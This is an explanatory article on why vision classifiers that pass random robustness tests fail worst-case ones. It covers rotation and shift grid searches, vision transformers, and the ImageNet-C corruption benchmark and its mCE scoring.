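# Why vision systems that pass basic robustness tests can fail stronger ones

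## What a robustness test measures

In computer vision, robustness is the ability of a system to keep giving correct answers when its images change in ways that should not alter the answer. For example, a system should still recognise a stop sign when the camera tilts or the lens fogs over. Most vision systems rely on neural networks, which are programs trained on example images, and developers test their robustness by changing test images and counting the errors. The simplest tests apply fixed or random changes, such as a rotation by a few degrees or a little blur. A network can do well on these tests but fail when someone searches for a rotation that causes an error, or when the images come from real use. The robustness gap is the difference between a system's results on a weaker test and on a stronger one.

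Researchers test for robustness partly because they cannot test for full correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what recognising a cat means, which is why people train a network to do it. Researchers can still require that a small change to a photograph not change the network's answer, and that requirement is precise enough to test and sometimes to prove. But it doesn't settle which changes count, how many of them may change the answer, or how thoroughly testers should search for ones that do.

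### The classifier, the image and the allowed changes

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, describes the usual design, in which the network takes the intensity of every pixel, computes a probability for each class (car, airplane and so on) and returns the most probable one. The classifier is right when $f(x)=y$, where $y$ is the correct label of $x$.

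A perturbation family is a set of allowed changes $T_d$ to an image, with parameters $d$ that range over a stated domain $D$. For rotations, $d$ is an angle and $D$ might run from −30 to 30 degrees. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) use a two-parameter family for lighting, in which every pixel value $v$ becomes $\alpha v+\beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The choice of domain matters because setting both parameters to zero turns the whole image black, and no one expects a right answer then. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a network robust for an image $x$ if its answer $f$ stays the same under every allowed change, so that $f(T_d(x))=f(x)$ for all $d$ in $D$. This condition compares the network's answers with each other, whereas accuracy compares them with the correct label $y$. A network that reads a handwritten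 7 as a 1, and keeps doing so under every change, therefore counts as robust for that image.

Much of the research uses a family with no such physical meaning, the epsilon-ball, which contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than epsilon. It is easy to define but represents ordinary lighting changes poorly. Kouvaros and Lomuscio show that brightening a handwritten digit moved it 17.16 from the original by their measure, while random noise moved it only 16.02, even though the noise made the digit harder to read. Any distance limit large enough to include the brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy one. Researchers use the separate term "corruption" for degradations such as blur, fog or compression that they apply without regard to the model.

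### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Take $n$ test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Choose a probability distribution over $D$, for instance one that makes all angles equally likely, and let $p_i$ be the chance that a random change makes the classifier wrong on image $i$:

$$p_i=\Pr_{d}\big[f(T_d(x_i))\neq y_i\big].$$

Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers over all images and random changes:

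$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-p_i).$$

Worst-case accuracy credits an image only if the classifier is right under every member of the family:

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{d\in D}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(T_d(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. One bad angle among thousands costs the whole image.

Papers use different names for $p_i$ and its complement. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) calls the chance that a prediction holds in the neighbourhood of one image "average-case robustness". *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the chance of failure "probabilistic vulnerability" and credits the approach to Webb and colleagues (2018).

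Average-case accuracy depends on the distribution of corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it using probabilities that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, so changing the estimated frequency of fog changes a network's score. Worst-case accuracy depends on which corruptions are included, but not on how often they occur.

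The position of the minimum also matters. In the formula above it is inside the sum, so the worst perturbation is chosen separately for each image, as in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the sum, which, read literally, means choosing one perturbation for all images. Suppose a family has ten angles and the test images fall into ten equal groups, and the classifier misclassifies each group at just one angle, different for each group. Accuracy is then 90% at every angle, but worst-case accuracy is zero because every image is misclassified at some angle.

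### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A fails on every perturbation of 10% of the images and on no perturbation of the rest, while model B fails on 10% of the perturbations of every image. Both have an average-case accuracy of 90%, but worst-case accuracy is 90% for A and 0% for B.

Now let a tester draw $k$ perturbations at random for each image and credit the image only if the classifier gets all of them right. On an image with failure probability $p$, one draw misses the failures with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

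$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For model B, $p$ is 0.1, so all ten draws miss with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. The tester therefore finds a failure on about 65% of the images and reports an accuracy of about 35%. For model A, the tester reports an accuracy of 90% regardless of the number of draws.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 90% | about 35% |
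| Worst of 100 random draws | 90% | under 0.01% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Images with at most 5% of perturbations failing | 90% | 0% |
| Images with at most 10% of perturbations failing | 90% | 100% |

Over a test set, the expected result is the average of $(1-p_i)^k$. With one draw this is average-case accuracy, and as $k$ grows it falls towards the share of images with $p_i=0$. Even that share can exceed worst-case accuracy, because a single exact angle in a continuous range has probability zero and random draws will practically never hit it. If average-case accuracy is $a$, the worst-of-$k$ result lies between $a^k$ and $a$, with models B and A at the two extremes. Average-case accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but it gives no lower bound unless it is 100%.

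The last two rows of the table follow an idea from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which proposes a middle course in which a model gets credit for an image if the share of perturbations that make it fail stays within a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 5% model A is far ahead, and at 10% model B is. Which model is preferable depends on the use. B offers no protection against an opponent who can pick the perturbation. But if the disturbances are random and vary independently from one video frame to the next, a majority vote over five frames would make B right about 99% of the time, whereas A would still fail on the same tenth of its images.

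### When one test is stronger than another

One robustness property is stronger than another when the first implies the second. A classifier that is right on an image under all rotations up to 30 degrees is also right under all rotations up to 15 degrees, so the 30-degree property is stronger. One way to strengthen a test is to enlarge its family of perturbations. Worst-case accuracy can then only fall or stay the same, but average-case accuracy can rise. If model B's family is doubled by adding harmless perturbations, its average accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while its worst-case accuracy stays at zero.

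A better search of the same family also makes a test stronger. Trying every angle on a fine grid will usually find failures that ten random draws miss. A better search can still miss a failure that a random draw happens to find, so passing the stronger test does not guarantee passing the random one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the most damaging one. If those attacks include the random draws, a model that passes the combined test also passes on those draws.

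Robustness to attacks with one goal can also imply robustness to attacks with another. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model robust to untargeted attacks is also robust to targeted ones. Many pairs of robustness properties have no such relation. A rotation by a few degrees can change pixels along an edge by far more than a small epsilon, so correctness throughout the epsilon-ball does not establish correctness under rotation. Carlini and colleagues concede that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to more realistic ones. They judge, without proof, that a model lacking the first almost certainly lacks the second. Casadio and colleagues formally define several robustness properties,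 which are relevant to the aircraft taxiing classifier.

### Drawing, searching and proving

A tester can check a property in three ways, and a pass means something different in each.

**Drawing at random** estimates how often the classifier fails under the chosen distribution. If $k$ draws on an image produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate $p$ is below roughly $3/k$, the solution of $(1-p)^k=0.05$. After a thousand draws without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Random draws are therefore unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. By the same formula, a tester would need about three billion draws for a 95% chance. A draft international standard on statistical methods,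 ISO/IEC (2025), tells testers to document the intended domain of use and set the acceptable failure rate before the assessment. It also states that statistical methods can find counterexamples but can't provide a guarantee.

**Searching for a failure** uses more information from each trial. Before a network computes probabilities it computes a score $z$ for each class, and its margin of error is

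$$s(x)=\max_{y'\neq y}\,[z_{y'}(x)-z_y(x)],$$

the best wrong score minus the right one. The answer turns wrong about where $s$ reaches zero. A random draw records right or wrong, whereas a search also uses how near each trial came. In projected gradient descent, the most common method for epsilon-balls, the attacker starts at a random point in the ball, computes for every pixel which direction makes the network's error larger, takes a small step that way, moves any pixel that has left the ball back inside, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times.

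A search can miss harmful images that exist, so accuracy after a search is an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy. Sometimes a network's design makes the gradients that guide the search unreliable without removing the harmful images, which researchers call gradient masking. One check that Carlini and colleagues recommend is to try at least 10,000 random noise patterns on each image and confirm that they succeed less often than the attack. If they succeed more often, something is wrong with the attack. Image changes with few parameters, such as rotations and shifts, are easier to test because a tester can try nearly every combination on a grid.

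**Formal verification** aims to prove that there is no failure. According to ISO/IEC, it can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Kouvaros and Lomuscio encode the network and the image transformation as linear constraints, some of them over whole numbers, and use a solver to look for values of the transformation's parameters that change the label. Their method is complete, which means that it will find such values if they exist, given enough computing power. Albarghouthi contrasts complete methods with approximate ones, which run a whole set of images through the network at once.

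The share of images with a proof is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and so, for proofs that the label stays correct,

$$\text{share proved}\ \le\ A_{\text{worst}}\ \le\ \text{share that survives the search}.$$

When the outer two figures are close, worst-case accuracy is known to within a narrow range. The proof covers only the images checked, as Carlini and colleagues stress, and it applies to the network as the verifier modelled it; the draft ISO/IEC standard warns that changing numerical precision when moving a network to new hardware can affect its robustness. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that exact verification was often intractable even for modestly sized networks.

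Some methods fall between these. *PROVEN* (2018) certifies robustness with a stated probability, such as 99.99%, when something is known about the distribution of the perturbations. This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case one but covers a larger epsilon. ISO/IEC (2021) divides the methods differently, into statistical, formal and empirical.

### Two meanings of "adaptive", and what an attacker knows

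Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish "classifier-agnostic" perturbations from "classifier-tailored" ones. Artificial fog is classifier-agnostic because the tester generates it without using any network. Projected gradient descent produces classifier-tailored perturbations, since it computes each pixel pattern from the image and the network under attack. Any test that uses the network's responses to choose its perturbations is adaptive in a loose sense.

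Security researchers use "adaptive" in a narrower sense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of it. A defence is any component or training method added to make a network resist attack. Projected gradient descent with its default settings is fitted to the network but may not be fitted to the defence. If the defence masks gradients, an attacker who knows this can try a different loss function (the measure of error that the search increases) or recover the gradients from the network's answers to many queries. An attack labelled "adaptive" may still not be fitted to the defence, because Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers commonly reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without asking how to change it for the new one.

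A threat model states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, including knowledge of the defence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A system that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box attackers with the same goals and capabilities, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

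A white-box test, which assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model, can be useful even where the likely hazards are fog and camera tilt. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system fail, unforeseen chance events are unlikely to make it fail. The inference is much weaker in the other direction, because a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists but does not show how often it occurs.

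### Tests built around a task

A task-specific test bases its conditions and errors on the setting where the system is used. The conditions often come from the operational design domain, which is the developer's statement of when the system is meant to work. ISO/IEC gives the example of a face detector whose requirements specify faces at least 40 pixels high and wide, typically with more than 70% of the face visible.

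A task-specific test need not be logically stronger than a basic one, because it may count fewer errors. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues note, defenders may care only about malicious programs classified as harmless, not the reverse. A test for a car might likewise count a missed stop sign but not a mix-up between two parking signs, which makes it easier to pass than a test that counts every wrong label. If its images were taken in rain at night, it also includes conditions that a rotation test lacks. Passing one test then does not imply passing the other. A system may do better or worse on the task-specific test than on the basic one, and the comparison is informative only if one knows which conditions and errors changed.

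### Training on changed images

Developers improve robustness mainly by training on changed images, and the two common methods mirror the two accuracies. In data augmentation the network trains on randomly changed copies of its images, which lowers its average error over those changes. The benefit may stop at the kinds of change in the training set: Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016) in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. In adversarial training the developer first searches for the perturbation that harms the current network most and then trains on that one, over and over:

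$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{d\in D}\ L\big(f_\theta(T_d(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights and $L$ for the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the method as overly conservative, and for deep networks the inner maximum is a nonconvex problem, one in which a search can stop at a perturbation that is not the worst. Training therefore inherits the weakness of the search. If the attack in training fails to find harmful images reliably, Tramèr and colleagues warn, the network will not resist stronger attacks. Testing with that same attack would hide the problem, because the network has been tuned against it.

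## Rotations and shifts: random draws against exhaustive search

A rotation has one parameter, the angle, and a shift has two, the horizontal and vertical distances. With only three numbers to vary, a tester can search a grid of combinations. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared grid search with random draws and gradient search on the same networks. The networks are now old, but the comparison shows how much the results of a basic and a stronger test can differ for the same family of perturbations.

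### The family and the four tests

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. They used three standard sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, here 299 pixels wide). The largest shift was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Each change rotates the image by $\theta$ about its centre and then shifts it by $(\delta u,\delta v)$, so that the pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

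$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

Black pixels fill the parts of the frame that the image no longer covers.

The weakest of the four tests applies one random combination of rotation and shift to each image, and the worst-of-ten test draws ten and scores the worst. Gradient search runs 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the angle and the two shift distances, from a random start. The grid test tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counts an image as correct only if the network is right on every one.

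| Network, standard training | Unchanged | One random draw | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

The MNIST network classifies 94% of digits correctly under random rotations and shifts, but it classifies only 26% correctly at every point of the grid. On CIFAR-10, random draws already reduce accuracy a lot, and the grid search reduces it to almost zero. The grid figures are upper estimates of worst-case accuracy, because the network may fail at a combination between grid points. The angles are 2 degrees apart, and on ImageNet the shifts are 12 pixels apart.

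Testing rotations and shifts separately would have missed many of the failures. On the MNIST grid, shifts alone cause errors on 10% of the digits and rotations alone on 29%, so at most 39% of the digits fail under one or the other. 74% fail when the grid includes both together, so at least 35% fail only when a rotation is combined with a shift.

### Why gradient search did worse than ten random tries

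On CIFAR-10, gradient search left accuracy at 62.7%, far above the 20.1% of the worst-of-ten test and slightly above the 60.9% of a single random draw. This is surprising because gradient search uses full knowledge of the network and takes 200 steps, whereas the worst-of-ten test needs only ten answers from the network.

To find the reason, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The plots have many local maxima, most of them low. A search that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, where the network's answer is often still right. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives the search no useful direction. The angles that cause errors on an ImageNet photograph also fall into separate intervals, so a network can be wrong at one angle, right at a slightly larger one and wrong again further on.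 Ten random draws are spread across the range of angles and shifts, so each has its own chance of landing in one of these regions.

In an epsilon-ball, gradient search can adjust every pixel separately, and earlier researchers had found that the different maxima there have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches. Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, which gives the search few ways to escape a low maximum. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed, with the same 775 combinations, that grid search finds the most errors. A developer who ran only gradient search on the CIFAR-10 network would have overestimated its worst-case accuracy by at least 60 percentage points.

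### How the failures are spread over the images

The worst-of-ten result also gives information about which images fail. On CIFAR-10 a random draw caused an error 39% of the time. If every image had that same failure share, the formula for $k$ draws would give a worst-of-ten accuracy of

$$0.609^{10}\approx 0.7\%.$$

The measured figure was 20.1%, nearly thirty times as high. Some images must therefore fail under most perturbations and others under few. The images that the network gets wrong even when unchanged explain little of this. If those 7.4% always failed and the remaining errors were spread equally over the other images, worst-of-ten accuracy would still be only about 1.4%. On ImageNet, worst-of-ten accuracy would be 1.0% if every image failed equally often, but the measured figure was 47.8%.

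A model would match both CIFAR-10 figures, 61% average-case accuracy and 20% worst-of-ten accuracy, if it misclassified a third of the images at 5% of the perturbations and the other two thirds at 56%. The real distribution is surely smoother. Engstrom and colleagues counted the failing grid points for each image and found that most images failed at only a few, while a sizeable minority failed at 20% or more.

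Some images fail on a smaller share of perturbations than others, but they can still fail the grid test. An image that fails on 5% of the perturbations passes ten random draws about 60% of the time, but it fails the grid test if even one of the 775 points causes an error. That is why 20.1% of the CIFAR-10 images pass ten draws and only 2.8% pass the grid test.

### Training on rotated and shifted images

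The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which here means training on copies of the images with random rotations and shifts from the same family. On MNIST, this nearly closed the gap, raising grid accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, still 32 points below the augmented network's 90.9% on random draws.

On ImageNet, by contrast, the augmented network scored 66.0% on unchanged images, 68.6% on random draws and 32.9% on the grid. Augmentation raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points over standard training, and the gap between random draws and the grid widened from 32 points to 36. An image that the network misclassifies at only a few scattered angles adds little to the average loss used in training. Under shifts alone, grid accuracy fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. Augmentation also lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. A developer who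 tested only with random draws could still conclude that rotations and shifts no longer matter, because the network does slightly better on randomly changed images than on the originals.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried a form of adversarial training. For each training image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss. They chose random draws because gradient search was unreliable here and searching a full grid could have made training hundreds of times slower. Training on the worst of ten made it about six times slower. On ImageNet, this method raised grid accuracy to 52.8% and kept accuracy on unchanged images at 76.1%, so the ten-point drop that augmentation had caused was avoidable.

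They combined this with voting, which requires no retraining. The system classifies several copies of the incoming image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label.

| Training | CIFAR-10 grid | CIFAR-10 grid with voting | ImageNet grid | ImageNet grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8% | 7.9% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Augmentation | 58.9% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
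| Worst of ten | 69.2% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 71.2% | 81.5% | 50.2% | 56.2% |

In the last row, training includes rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13%, but the test transformations are the same as in the other rows. The best combinations reach a grid accuracy of about 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, which is still 12 and 18 points below their accuracy on unchanged images. Voting works well only if the network can already handle the copies. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.4%, and the standard MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

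### Whether cropping causes the failures

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so the networks may fail only because the object, or the part that identifies it, is missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with a black border wide enough that no rotation or shift could remove any of the original, and trained new networks on the bordered images.

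Grid accuracy remained very low even when borders prevented any loss of image content, so lost content cannot explain the remaining failures. The standard CIFAR-10 network scored 91.8% on unchanged bordered images and 6.6% on the grid. On ImageNet, the scores were 73.6% on unchanged bordered images and 15.4% on the grid, compared with 31.4% on the grid with cropping.

The black border might itself confuse a network, so they also filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. The standard CIFAR-10 network scored 5.4% on this version of the grid. The type of filling did matter for networks trained with augmentation. One trained with black filling scored 59.9% on the black grid but 40.6% on the mirrored one, while one trained with mirrored filling scored 54.0% on the mirrored grid but 41.5% on the black one. Part of what these networks had learned was therefore specific to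 the filling, an artefact of the test. A tilted camera produces neither black nor mirrored corners, so an augmented network's grid accuracy may not carry over to a real camera.

### Networks trained to resist pixel changes

Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks that had undergone adversarial training against small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, such a network scored 6.0% on the grid, against 2.8% for the standard one, but was 12 points less accurate on unchanged images. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 1.2% on the grid, against 26.0% for the standard one. Shifts of at most 3 pixels were enough to reduce its accuracy to 34.1%, while the standard network still scored 89.8%.

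These results support what Carlini and colleagues conceded about more realistic changes. When Engstrom and colleagues applied both kinds of change at once, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. A network can thus score well on one family of changes and still have almost no worst-case accuracy on another.

### Shifts on newer networks

Many vision systems now use vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process them together with information about their positions. Moving the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Large versions trained on broad collections of images serve as foundation models, which developers reuse for many tasks.

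Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured the effect of shifts on two such models: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and open-CLIP, which learned to match images with text. They moved a crop 224 pixels wide within an image 256 pixels wide, so one strip of the scene left the frame and another entered, as happens when a camera turns slightly. They measured agreement, the share of images on which the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. They did this first for the label and then for the representation, the list of numbers the network computes for an image, which other programs use as input. They counted a representation as unchanged if its closest match among 1,300 images of the same class remained the same picture.

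| Network, shift size 9 pixels | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same closest match, random shift | Same closest match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 69.8% | 63.4% | 10.4% |
| open-CLIP | 90.5% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| DINOv2 | 95.9% | 84.2% | 74.8% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 97.2% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 63.1% |

For labels, the gap between random and worst shifts is 22 points with ResNet-50, the older type of network that Engstrom and colleagues used for ImageNet. The gap is 12 points for DINOv2 and 25 for open-CLIP, so large-scale training narrowed it in one case and not in the other, though the open-CLIP comparison is loose because its labels come from a different kind of classifier. The representations are much less stable than the labels. For DINOv2, the worst shift of just one pixel changes the closest match for 38% of the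 images. A developer who uses DINOv2 for a new task inherits that instability, which a test of its ImageNet labels would hardly reveal.

The last row of the table shows a remedy that needs no training. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the input image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. Two slightly shifted versions of a scene share most of their crops, so the rule usually selects the same one in both. Even a random scoring pattern works if it is fixed, so the rule doesn't need to find the object. The remedy lowered accuracy on unshifted images from 84.1% to 82.4%.

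Michaeli and Soudry (2025) changed the network itself in *Alias-Free ViT*. When a network reduces an image's resolution, it keeps only some positions, so a small shift can change how fine detail comes out, an effect known as aliasing. Their design filters out the finest detail before each reduction and replaces the standard attention step, in which patches exchange information, with one whose output shifts along with its input. They measured worst-case accuracy over every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, 169 in all.

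| Network | Unchanged | Same label after a random shift | Worst of 169 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, original | 70.4% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, redesigned | 70.5% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| XCiT-Small, original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| XCiT-Small, redesigned | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% |

The original XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, loses 11 points to shifts of no more than 6 pixels, so the newer architecture did not remove the problem. The redesign reduces the loss to half a point, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. These shifts are cyclic, meaning that pixels leaving one side of the image reappear on the other, which does not happen when a real camera moves. With realistic shifts, the redesigned network still did better than the other transformers that Michaeli and Soudry tested, but their guarantee does not cover that case.

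They also tested an alternative design that gives exactly the same answer after every whole-pixel cyclic shift. Its XCiT-Small version kept its score of 81.3% across the 169 whole-pixel shifts, but fell to 78.2% on a grid of half-pixel steps, even though those shifts went only half as far. Its robustness to whole-pixel shifts therefore did not extend to the positions between them.

### Rotations and viewpoints on newer networks

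There is less evidence on rotation. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that exact consistency under rotation is hard to build into a transformer because the position information attached to the patches breaks the symmetry. Researchers can build it into convolutional networks such as ResNets, but this restricts their design. For transformers, the paper therefore examines only whether a small rotation causes a small change in the position information.

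A fixed rotation, chosen without any search, can still do great damage. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier used DINOv2's features to label the regions of an image, and was scored by how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Turning the image by 90 degrees lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.456, whereas a cyclic shift left it at 0.760. But 90 degrees is far outside the 30-degree range that Engstrom and colleagues used, and neither paper compares random with worst-case rotations on a current network. There is good evidence that designers can narrow the gap between random and worst-case results for shifts, but these results leave the question open for rotations.

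A change of viewpoint is harder to test because moving the camera around an object brings different sides of it into view. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that the scores of every model tested, including DINOv2 and CLIP, fell as the viewing angle moved away from the reference view, with the fastest drop over the first few steps. These scores are averages, which may hide much worse results at particular views. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) came closer to a worst case by ranking views of computer-rendered objects from easiest to hardest. The accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP model fell steeply towards the hardest views. They attribute such weaknesses partly to training photographs, which mostly show objects upright and in good light.

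One remedy is to generate other views of the object, score how typical each one looks and classify the most typical. This raised accuracy on difficult views by 50%. It cannot guarantee the right answer, because the system may choose the same wrong view every time, and an image taken from one side does not show the other. Some views are uninformative for people too, and *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure. A worst-case score over all viewpoints would count an error there as a failure of the network, so a tester first has to decide from which views a competent observer could recognise the object.

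## Image corruption benchmarks and the corruptions they leave out

Fog, snow and blur vary in many more ways than rotations and shifts, and researchers usually test vision systems against them with a fixed collection of degraded images. The best-known collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Because it is fixed and public, researchers can compare results directly, but they also know in advance which corruptions it includes.

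### How ImageNet-C scores a network

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. The programs vary the details where possible, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. Developers may train their networks on other distortions, but the benchmark's rules discourage training on these 15.

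Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) over all types, are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

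As an invented example, suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80% from the mildest severity to the strongest, and AlexNet's are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The sums are 265 and 375, so the network's corruption error for fog is 265/375, or about 71%.

The published values for ResNet-50, trained only on clean images, are:

| Group | Corruption error of ResNet-50, in % |
|---|---|
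| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic stretching 85, pixelation 77, JPEG compression 77 |

These rounded values average 76.9 (1,153 / 15), close to the published mCE of 76.7. An mCE of 76.7 means that ResNet-50 makes roughly 77% as many errors as AlexNet. Some later papers instead report the share of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

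### What the average leaves out

A second network with fog error rates of 45%, 48%, 52%, 58% and 62%, which also total 265, would get the same corruption error as the first. But at the highest severity it would fail on 62% of the images, while the first would fail on 80%, so a developer who expects dense fog would prefer the second.

At severity 5, the highest level, people may not recognise the object either. *SwordBench* (2026) therefore excludes that level, even though CLIP's accuracy drops most there.

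Averaging over corruption types can hide a network's weaknesses. VGG-19, an older network, does better than AlexNet overall, with an mCE of 88.9, but its corruption error for pixelation is 102, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Training that helps with one corruption can hurt performance on others. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks significantly worse under severe fog and severe contrast changes.

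The mCE gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, regardless of how often they occur in the real world. Three of them are noise, so noise makes up a fifth of the score even for a system whose camera produces little noise. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) proposes reporting the spread of accuracy across conditions alongside the mean, and tests corruptions in pairs.

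A network can also get a lower mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore provide a second measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. If the first network in the fog example had a clean error of 24% and AlexNet had one of 43.5%, the relative corruption error would be (265 − 120)/(375 − 217.5), or 92%, instead of 71%. By this measure, ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet, even though its mCE was far lower.

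### Measuring how close the training is to the test

After 2019, researchers proposed several kinds of data augmentation that greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C. They usually excluded the test corruptions from the training changes to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed why that precaution may not be enough. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with one simple kind of image change, overlaying several changed copies of a picture, and tested it on motion blur, which no network had seen in training. Overlaid copies of a picture look like a blurred one when the copies are shifted, and networks trained with geometric changes such as shifts did much better than the baseline. Networks trained with colour changes gained nothing.

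To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each image change $t$ by its average effect on a network's last hidden layer. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers in that layer for image $x$, then

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

Two changes are similar if their lists $\phi$ are close together. The network that supplies $h$ has had only default training, so it has not learned any of the augmentations under study.

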